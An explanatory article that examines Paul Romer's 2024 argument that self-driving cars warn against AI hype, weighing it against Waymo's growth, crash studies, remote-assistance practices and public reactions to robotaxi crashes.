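# Paul Romer on self-driving cars as a warning about AI

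## What Romer said about self-driving cars and AI

The American economist Paul Romer argued in 2024 that the technology industry had overpromised on self-driving cars, and that people were about to make the same mistake with artificial intelligence (AI). He made the argument in two interviews published that May, one on a business podcast and one on television. He said the cars had improved fast at first and then run into situations too uncommon to prepare for, and that betting on AI because of its early progress would lead to similar disappointments. Driverless taxi services have grown since he spoke, and their growth offers a way to test his argument.

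### An optimist about technology

Romer won half of the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics "for integrating technological innovations into long-run macroeconomic analysis", according to the Nobel Prize's *Paul M. Romer*. William Nordhaus won the other half. In Romer's theory, economies grow because entrepreneurs and researchers search for new ideas in the hope of profit. *Paul Romer: Ideas, Nonrivalry, and Endogenous Growth*, a review of his work, traces rising living standards to one property of ideas, called nonrivalry. Only one farmer can use a tractor at a time, but any number of factories can use the same tractor design at once.

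He has also run a technology business, Aplia, an online-education company that he later sold. The World Economic Forum's *Paul M. Romer* lists him as its founder and owner from 2001 to 2007. Bole's *Cracking the Code* (2026), an article in Boston College's business-school magazine, reports that he taught himself to program at 63 and joined the college in 2023. He launched the Center for the Economics of Ideas there and teaches a course on the programming language Python.

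Romer's doubts drew notice partly because of who he was. In *AI Hype and Skepticism*, the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast episode that contains most of his remarks on self-driving cars, he recalled that he used to call himself the most optimistic economist he knew. He regretted failing to foresee how unequally people would share the gains, but thought he had been roughly right about the technology. In 2018, a profile in the NZ Herald still described him as enthusiastic about AI's potential. This background doesn't make him an authority on robotics, and his recorded remarks on self-driving cars amount to a few minutes of conversation.

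### What "self-driving" covers

Much of the confusion about broken promises comes from using one word for very different machines. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels:

- **Level 0:** the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the software controls either steering or speed.
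- **Level 2:** the software controls both, while the person watches the road and stays responsible.
- **Level 3:** the software drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the software drives by itself within an operating area, meaning the streets, weather and hours its developer designed it for. If it cannot continue, it has to bring the car to a safe state without relying on a person inside.
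- **Level 5:** the software can drive anywhere, in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

Driver assistance means levels 1 and 2, although Tesla sold it under the name "Full Self-Driving". A robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver in the car, needs level 4. Nobody sells a level 5 car. A robotaxi senses the road with some mix of cameras, radar, microphones and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* describes how AI in the car and in remote data centers then interprets those signals and reacts to them.

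A level 4 system has to be much more reliable than a level 2 system. A level 2 system can fail every hundred miles and still be pleasant to use because the driver catches the failure, but a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

### The promises

Four well-known forecasts show what the industry had led people to expect.

| Who and when | The promise | Where things stood at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
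| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's car project, by then a separate company called Waymo, was giving trial rides to selected residents around Phoenix, Arizona, with an employee at the wheel |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
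| General Motors, November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise would launch a driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019, and first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none; that October it gave a small group of customers a test version of driver assistance that they had to supervise |

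These misses differ considerably in size. Brin was off by about three years if the test is a driverless ride open to the public, which Waymo began offering in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Musk predicted a million robotaxis, and there were none. The record clearly shows overpromising, but it is weaker evidence that the technology had failed, since a technology can succeed years later than promised.

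By early 2024, though, it was common to see self-driving cars as a failure. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In February 2024, Apple shut down a car project that it had pursued for about a decade without showing a car to the public.

### 2015: a city without drivers

Romer had talked about self-driving cars long before that, and in a different spirit. On 24 February 2015 he recorded an episode of the economics podcast EconTalk, mainly about cities, with its host, Russ Roberts. NYU Stern's *In an in-depth interview, Prof. Paul Romer shares his thoughts on urbanization* (2015) announced the episode that March. Fuller's *Russ Roberts & Paul Romer on Urban Growth* lists how autonomous vehicles might affect land use in cities as one of the episode's topics.

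Afflictor's blog post *I Tell Students To Think Of Cities As Intermediate Entities* reproduces parts of the conversation, including one of Romer's remarks about self-driving cars. Romer was explaining "reform zones", new places whose residents choose to move in and so accept unusual rules without coercion. He suggested that one such zone in the United States might require every vehicle to drive itself. A government would struggle to impose that on an existing city, for technical and political reasons, but a new city could try it and others could learn from the result. Roberts liked the idea but objected that the free land was in places like the middle of Nebraska, where he did not want to live.

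This was a thought experiment about rules, and Romer didn't predict when such cars would be ready. It is therefore weak evidence that he believed in self-driving cars in 2015 and lost faith later. He did suggest that automation is easier to introduce in a place set up for it than on streets full of human drivers, and he returned to a similar idea nine years later.

### May 2024: "a bust"

The podcast *Me, Myself, and AI* comes from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG. MIT Learn's catalogue entry, *AI Hype and Skepticism* (2024), dates Romer's episode to 14 May 2024. It was probably recorded some weeks earlier, because he said Apple had "just" cancelled its project. The hosts were Sam Ransbotham, a professor of analytics at Boston College who works with Romer there, and Shervin Khodabandeh, a senior partner at BCG.

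Ransbotham opened by asking where AI belonged on a scale that ran from fire and the steam engine down to the Segway and Clippy, Microsoft's much-mocked animated paperclip. Romer said people were buying too much of the hype. He thought the real revolution was visible in the war in Ukraine, where sensors and devices were letting people do things they could never do before. Most people, he said, pictured AI through the self-driving car, as a machine that replaces a person. He said the self-driving car "was supposed to be" AI's killer application but was turning out to be "a bust". He cited Apple, saying there was a reason the company had given up.

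Khodabandeh pushed back on AI in general, saying that machines were taking over abilities that had belonged only to humans, and doing it faster each time. Computer vision had taken perhaps ten years to pass human ability, he said, while summarizing books and creating images had taken a year or two. He asked whether AI would not do far more of what humans do in another three, five or ten years. Romer answered that the lasting arrangement was to keep a "human in the loop", his phrase for a person who remains part of doing the task. He specified that the person was needed to get the job done, not as an ethical safeguard or a form of supervision. His example was Whisper, an AI system that turns recorded speech into text, which came close to working unattended but still left mistakes for him to fix.

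Romer then used self-driving cars as an example of early progress that had misled people, because developers were now encountering road situations so rare that they had seen few or no examples of them. He asked Khodabandeh whether autonomous vehicles would work and whether there was money in them.

Khodabandeh said he did not know the full economics. He did expect autonomous vehicles, taken together, to make far fewer errors and cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, "maybe" in ten years and "maybe" in five, but not in one or two. Counting from the interview, that would be around 2029 to 2034.

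Ransbotham added that self-driving cars should be compared with real drivers, who had been involved in about 43,000 deaths in the United States the year before. He also wanted to split the problem up, and found it much easier to imagine progress on long-haul trucking before progress on Boston's narrow streets. His advice to split the problem has held up better than his guess about the order. When the episode appeared, Waymo was already charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco, where many streets are also difficult to drive. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, didn't begin driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston until spring 2025.

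Romer said he was still "a lot more skeptical" than his hosts, but he expected semiautonomous or fully autonomous vehicles in some new domains, such as tractors, which the manufacturer John Deere was working to automate. He again cited Apple, which he said had invested a good deal and concluded there was no money to be made. He also argued that statistics would not settle the matter, because "voters are not going to accept machines that kill people", even if those machines are safer than human drivers on average.

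Apple's decision to stop working on a car is weaker evidence than this conversation suggests. Apple had never run a taxi service, and according to press reports from the project's last months, it was planning a car with driver assistance only. Its withdrawal shows that one rich company no longer liked its prospects in the car business. Waymo does not come up, though its results were the most directly relevant to Romer's question.

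### May 2024: the warning about AI

Two weeks later, on 29 May, Romer spoke to Bloomberg TV about AI at a UBS investment conference in Hong Kong, using self-driving cars as an example. He said there was "way too much confidence about the future trajectory of AI" and that people who extrapolated from recent progress risked making a very serious mistake. Bloomberg's *Nobel laureate Romer says AI hype risks repeat of crypto bubble* reports that he saw self-driving cars as the key cautionary tale. It adds that companies like Tesla had promised fully self-driving cars for years but had failed to deliver them because of problems with reliability and rare cases.

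Those lines about cars are the reporter's paraphrase, and it is unclear whether Romer or the reporter chose Tesla as the example. Business Insider's *AI mania is just 'typical bubble hype' like the crypto craze* (2024) quotes the same interview at some length, including his comparison of AI with cryptocurrencies, but does not mention cars. The choice of Tesla matters because in May 2024 Tesla sold driver assistance and had no robotaxis. The case against self-driving cars in the two interviews therefore relies on Tesla, whose cars still needed drivers, and a company that had abandoned its car.

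The fullest version of the parallel comes from a weaker source, *The AI Bubble*, a promotional page from Stern Strategy Group, the agency that books Romer as a speaker. The page was last modified in February 2025. According to the agency, he predicts that the history of the driverless car will repeat itself "over and over again" in AI, with rapid progress that brings a promised result close but not all the way, which is not good enough when lives are at stake. The page also expands on the tractor example, describing the useful machines as autonomous tractors that follow one driven by a farmer. If that is what Romer had in mind on the podcast, his favorite case of working autonomy still involves a human driver. However, the wording is mostly the agency's, and an agency selling a speaker has reason to make his thesis sound bolder than he did.

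### Since 2024

Romer's latest known firmly dated statement about self-driving cars is from May 2024. He ended the podcast by proposing to come back in a year to check which way things had gone, and Khodabandeh replied that at the current rate it should perhaps be every six months. No second episode appears to have followed. The list of posts on Romer's website, which runs to 2025, has no titles about cars.

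In a 2025 lecture at the Lindau meeting, which brings Nobel laureates together with young economists, Romer called chatbots like ChatGPT "a disaster" and said "We should have strangled them in the crib", as Lemm reports in *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Unlike his complaint about cars, this one was about scientific communication. He worried that chatbots would garble what scientists say and that readers would be unable to check who had really said what.

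Romer's view seems to have shifted on one point. In the podcast he had called the belief that AI can write software the biggest misconception about AI. By June 2026 he was telling Bole that coding was becoming "very powerful, and very dangerous", partly because of AI-generated tools, which at least concedes that the tools have some effect. There are no reports of him drawing any conclusion from this about cars.

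### The claims to check

Romer's argument contains five claims that evidence can support or undermine, though he never set them out as a list. Finding the first four true or false would not settle the fifth.

1. **Rare cases are very hard to solve.** He offered this as the reason that rapid early progress in self-driving had slowed. It predicts that driverless services will have trouble spreading beyond a few easy places.
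2. **The job needs people.** He said this of AI in general and expected it always to hold. For robotaxis the test is how much of the driving, if any, still depends on staff outside the car.
3. **Voters will reject machines that kill, even if those machines are safer than human drivers on average.** What governments and the public do after a fatal crash is the evidence to look for here.
4. **There is little money in it.** Romer put this partly as a question, and his only support was Apple's decision to stop. The accounts of companies that actually carry passengers are a better guide.
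5. **AI will follow the same pattern.** Other uses of AI will also improve quickly, come close to working without people, and stay there for much longer than enthusiasts expect. This is the claim the other four are meant to serve, and the one for which his own recorded words are thinnest.

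## Rapid early progress and the rare cases that follow

On the podcast, Romer described a forecasting mistake. A new technology improves quickly, and people extrapolate that it will soon reach some goal, such as a car with no driver. Then "the diminishing returns or the extra effort" arrive sooner than they expected, which for cars means rare cases, and those who bet on the early pace lose. In MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript, he also suggests looking at where people have already taken the human completely out of the loop, and distrusting the extrapolation if there are few such cases.

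The industry's missed promises fit the first two steps well. The third needs explaining, because it isn't obvious why a system that handles nearly everything should struggle for years with the rest. The fourth follows only if the delay lasts longer than the bet, since diminishing returns can still produce a working product for a company that can afford to wait.

### Why the last part takes so long

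Developers improve a self-driving system partly by finding situations that it handles badly, and it takes a lot of driving to find the rare ones. Suppose that the tenth most common kind of situation is 100 times rarer than the most common kind, the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer, and so on (frequency falls with the square of the rank). After n encounters, a fleet has probably met the kinds that turn up more often than once in n, which are roughly the √n most common. The kinds it has never met then make up a share of driving proportional to 1/√n. A hundred times the miles cuts that share only tenfold:

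| Miles driven by the fleet | Miles that contain something new to it |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The starting figure is invented, and on real roads the share of miles that bring something new may fall faster or more slowly than the square root implies. But the model explains why oddities seem to multiply as a service grows. If a fleet drives a hundred times as many miles a week and the share that bring something new falls to a tenth of what it was, the fleet still meets ten times as many new situations a week. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "one in a million events" that its cars deal with every week.

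The model leaves out a car's ability to handle a situation it has never met, for example by braking for an object it doesn't recognize. It also leaves out the ways developers can prepare for events without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo accepts that it can't find every rare case by driving, so it runs simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what its car does. It also trains part of its software using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, so that the car can draw on knowledge from outside driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Romer's argument would be much stronger if developers could learn only from miles driven on the road.

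Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, attributes the slowdown to the difficulty of making the cars reliable. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the process a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second nine, 99.9% is the third, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years. Around 2014, he had taken a faultless demonstration ride in a Waymo car and thought then that the product was very close.

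Driving needs a lot of nines. On ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo drove, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, put the human rate at about four police-reported crashes per million miles. People therefore get through 99.9996% of miles without such a crash, which is five nines. For deaths, at roughly one per 90 million miles nationally, the figure is close to eight. A driver assistance system that needs rescuing every hundred miles has two. At Karpathy's pace of about two years per nine, the remaining three to six would take six to twelve years, all of it after the product already seemed impressive. (This is a rough guide, since he didn't define his nines per mile.)

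Constant work per nine is the more hopeful of the two models, because in the square-root model each new nine takes a hundred times as many miles as the last. Karpathy still told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done", and by "done" he meant that people would no longer bother to get a driver's license. Romer's test is easier to pass, since it requires only that cars somewhere drive without a human in the loop.

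### How far driverless services have spread

Waymo's driverless service has grown a great deal since Romer's interviews. If rare cases were as hard to handle as he thought, driverless services should have stayed confined to a few easy places.

| Waymo | Mid-2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per week | About 50,000 (May) | About 500,000 (early in the year) |
| Cars | About 670 (June) | More than 3,600 (September) |
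| Metropolitan areas | 3 (May) | 13 (September) |
| Driverless miles to date | 22 million (June) | 271 million (June) |

The fleet and area figures for 2026 are Bloomberg estimates, reproduced in a blog post, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The current number of rides is probably higher than the table suggests, because *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September. Early in 2026 Waymo opened in four cities on a single day, which would be hard if every new city brought years of new problems.

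Robotaxi services have not yet been tested in some difficult conditions. According to Herger, the Houston service covers about 130 square kilometers, less than a tenth of the city. Nearly all the places on the list are warm. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Denver opened to the public in September, along with San Diego and Tampa. Denver is the only place on the list with regular heavy snow, and its first winter of public service has only just begun.

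Other companies' progress is uneven. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its best week of October 2025, so the result doesn't depend on one company. The Economist noted that Tesla's robotaxis still carried a human safety monitor in late 2025. Tesla began giving some rides in Austin without one in January 2026. Aurora's trucks had covered about 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025, but their manufacturer had asked for an observer to sit in the driver's seat without driving.

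### How much driving a proof takes

A driverless service could spread and still be dangerous, so the test must also cover safety. People care most about deaths, which are so rare that proving a fleet safe takes enormous mileage. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated the minimum in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet kills people at the human rate of r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with no deaths therefore has to drive about 3/r miles before anyone can say with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this is about 275 million miles. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

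The calculation has hardly changed since. About 100 people die on US roads each day, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles and the required distance is about 270 million miles. Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It had passed 220 million by the end of March, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so it was adding about 50 million a quarter.

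Waymo has therefore driven just far enough, but by the end of 2025 at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so two deaths instead of none raise the required distance to about 6.3/r, or 570 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

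A local comparison is somewhat more favorable to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times in 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have a 6% chance of being involved in two or fewer. This suggests Waymo is safer, but the evidence falls short of the usual 95% standard, and a third fatal crash would weaken it considerably.

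### What the crash studies found

Less severe crashes are common enough to give firmer answers. The study by Teoh and colleagues is the most useful because Waymo didn't pay for it. Teoh and colleagues work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, and the institute supported the study.

The researchers began with the crash reports that self-driving companies filed with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report tiny bumps that human drivers never mention, so a raw count would make self-driving cars look worse than they were. Removing duplicates and incidents that didn't belong reduced 1,692 records to 736 crashes. The researchers then read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for about a fifth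 of the crashes, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Waymo's cars had driven 50 million miles in that mode, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, where people crash more often than in the other cities. That could have exaggerated the overall reduction, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of 67%.

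The study has weak points. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo, since other companies don't publish comparable figures. The human drivers were also spread over wider urban areas than the ones Waymo served. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The study found no advantage for cyclists, with three crashes, a rate 1.19 times the human one (interval 0.38 to 3.69). The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful person.

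Waymo's own studies cover more miles and report larger gains. In a 2025 paper, Waymo safety researchers Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The company's latest analysis, which covers five metropolitan areas through June 2026, found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and 82% fewer with any injury, according to Carscoops. Waymo estimates that the second figure amounts to 841 injury crashes avoided, which implies that its cars were in about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance can't explain the difference between counts this large, but a badly chosen benchmark could explain some of it. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

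Insurance claims don't depend on which crashes get reported to the police. The Economist cites another study that Waymo took part in, this one with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25 million miles.

The trend in Waymo's safety record matters as much to Romer's argument as its level. If rare cases had become more of a problem as the service spread, Waymo's safety advantage should have shrunk. Waymo (2024) reported 73% fewer injury crashes after 22 million miles, and the figure is now 82% after twelve times as many miles. The methods and the mix of cities have changed, so this is weak evidence of improvement, but it shows no sign of the decline he would have predicted.

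### Rare cases that got through

The cars have failed to handle some odd situations, and the recalls that followed show what rare cases look like. In these recalls, the company notifies the federal regulator of a defect and changes the software in every affected car.

In December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. The software had misjudged how a vehicle in that position would move, and Waymo recalled 444 cars. In May 2024, a week after Romer's podcast appeared, an empty Waymo in Phoenix drove into a telephone pole in an alley. The pole stood at road level with no curb around it, and the software had underestimated the damage from hitting it. Waymo recalled all 672 cars in its fleet.

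The towed truck shows a danger that human drivers don't pose, because a fault in shared software is present in every car at once, not just one. Shared software also makes faults easier to fix, since a single update reaches the whole fleet, while millions of people who text while driving can't be corrected that way.

The problem with school buses was harder to fix. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and children are getting on or off. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses about 20 times, in some cases after the company had changed its software to prevent it. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that December, and the district reported further violations afterwards. This is the best evidence for Romer's view since he spoke, but it is odd evidence, because stopped school buses are common and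 developers could easily have anticipated them. The cars didn't hit anyone, so the crash rates above don't include these violations.

### Being better than people without solving everything

Romer's hosts had replied that self-driving cars should be compared with real drivers, who are far from perfect. A rare case matters in proportion to how often it comes up and how much harm it does. People cope well with many strange situations, but they cause much harm in familiar ones by looking at a phone or driving drunk. A machine that is worse than people at handling towed trucks can therefore be much safer overall. Consistent with this, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, though that figure is based on only two crashes.

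This reply is right about crashes and answers most of Romer's argument as applied to cars. The rare cases were "very hard to solve", but the companies didn't need to solve all of them before removing the driver. The reply is less convincing about failures that don't cause crashes, such as those involving school buses, and about the possibility that a shared fault could injure many people before anyone corrects it. A good average over 271 million miles can't rule out such a fault.

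Waymo, the industry's leader, still agrees with part of what Romer said. In an August interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued that better AI models would not be enough on their own. Some rivals, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, use a single neural network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried this and found that such systems could not "meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo adds lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate system that checks each planned path before the car follows it. In an accompanying post, Waymo calls the attempt to reach full autonomy by improving driver assistance a "false summit", which is close to Romer's complaint about early progress.

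Waymo has a commercial reason to say so. As Axios points out, the standards it wants regulators to adopt favor a company with more than 15 years of testing. Waymo's claim is also about how to achieve self-driving, whereas Romer doubted that it would be achieved. Waymo began in 2009, before modern deep learning, and has since rebuilt its software around larger AI models. If a newer company matched its crash record within a few years using cameras and a single neural network, much of the long delay would seem to be the result of starting early, and rare cases would seem easier to handle than either Romer or Waymo believes.

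## Remote helpers, public acceptance and profit

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but people still help them remotely. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, won't call this autonomous driving because there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Romer had said that AI would go on needing people "just to get the job done", and the best test of that claim for cars is how much these helpers do.

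### How a car asks for help

Companies distinguish two kinds of help from a distance. In remote assistance, staff answer a car's questions or suggest a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car directly. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about both. Those that replied included Aurora (2026), Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. Waymo's reply describes a request in the most detail:

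1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request to a pool of helpers. It may do so even when it could carry on confidently. Nobody watches a particular car in case it gets into trouble.
2. The car goes on making its own decisions while it waits. Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before a helper answers.
3. Otherwise, a helper trained for that type of request looks at video from the car and replies. Some requests only ask whether the cabin is clean or empty, while others ask for a path around an obstacle.
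4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and can delay or reject it.
5. The helper goes back to the pool. The exchange usually takes seconds.

About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines, and a message between them and a car takes about a quarter of a second each way. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A delay that long is acceptable for advice because the car does its own emergency braking.

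The car's ability to reject bad advice is a limited safeguard. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it wrong information. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

If nobody answers, the companies say, the vehicle can get itself to safety. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway. Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving, although it has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

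When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, it also had an employee in each car who could stop the vehicle. By August 2026 the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without these safety monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without monitors by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo's cars drive about four times that distance in a week.

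### How many cars each helper covers

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. It concludes that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves.

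That conclusion is probably right, but the figure of 43 cars per helper includes many that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars were together driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming they averaged 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 were driving at any moment, or 23 per helper. If each helper dealt with one car at a time and was never idle, a car would have a person's attention for at most about 4% of its driving time.

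Remote helpers can step in often even if they assist a car only a small share of the time. In late 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff were stepping in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Knowing how often helpers intervene would do more to settle the argument than knowing the staffing ratio, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially, but it treats the number as a trade secret.

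### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a helper to confirm that they can cross. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car waits for the answer once it has sent this request. In its reply to Markey, written 18 days later, Waymo emphasized cars that resolve their requests themselves.

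The arrangement worked for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At around 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, the helpers fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Heavy traffic caused some of these stops, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car by hand. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 of these retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once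 spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. A new state law limits such waits to 30 seconds.

A shared pool of helpers is efficient because cars normally run into trouble at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help with the same question on the same evening. Stanford CIS, a law-school research center, pointed out that stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Freeing one car could therefore depend on moving another first.

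Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's explanation that it wrote the rule for requesting confirmation when its fleet was small and hadn't revised it as the fleet grew. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests, and it now notifies cars when an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. City supervisors also wanted more staff, but much of the remedy was to reduce the cars' reliance on people.

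### A person in every task, or somewhere in the system

Whether all this counts for or against Romer depends on what he meant by a human in the loop. His example was Whisper, the transcription system, whose mistakes he corrected himself. If he meant that a person would contribute to nearly every task, Tesla's service, with a monitor in each car, fits his description, but Waymo's doesn't seem to. At Waymo, people step in when the car can't continue by itself and give a second opinion when it probably could.

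If Romer meant only that there would be people somewhere in the system, he was right, as events in San Francisco showed. Koopman expects this to last. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he says the industry keeps wrongly assuming that remote assistants are about to disappear. But on this reading, Romer's claim rules out very little. Elevators have emergency phones with a person at the other end, and nobody concludes from this that elevators still need operators.

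The podcast conversation supports the stricter reading. In MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript, Khodabandeh agrees that AI will always need a human in the loop, and says only that it will need "a lot less" of one. Romer still thought they disagreed. If they did, he must have meant more than a few people in the background. One helper for dozens of cars is much closer to what Khodabandeh described. Romer could reply that technology has made such a helper a more powerful worker, which is how he thinks AI should be used. That reply would be stronger if helpers contributed to most rides, but Waymo hasn't published figures showing whether they do.

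### Machines that kill people

Romer based his claim about voters on air travel. He said that flying is already much safer than taking a bus or train, yet the public clearly doesn't want it to become more dangerous.

People keep flying even though airliners occasionally kill passengers, so the comparison doesn't show that voters will reject any machine that kills people. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, US regulators grounded the model for 20 months and then let it fly again. If robotaxis are treated the same way, the public will hold them to a much stricter standard than human drivers, and regulators will suspend them when they fall short, but deaths alone won't end the business.

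Cruise's history appears to support Romer. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and Vogt resigned. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

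The robotaxi company collapsed after a crash that killed nobody, but Waymo kept running in the same city and grew quickly there. Authorities in Arizona had also punished one company and let the technology continue. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. Two and a half years after Herzberg's death, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the same metropolitan area.

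Driverless Waymos had been involved in two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, and neither led to the company losing a permit. In both, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, so they are poor tests of Romer's claim. A death that a robotaxi plainly caused would be a much harder test. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in October 2025 that she thought society would accept such a death, but she has an obvious interest in saying so. Later that month a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District, and a city supervisor called for letting county voters decide whether to allow driverless cars.

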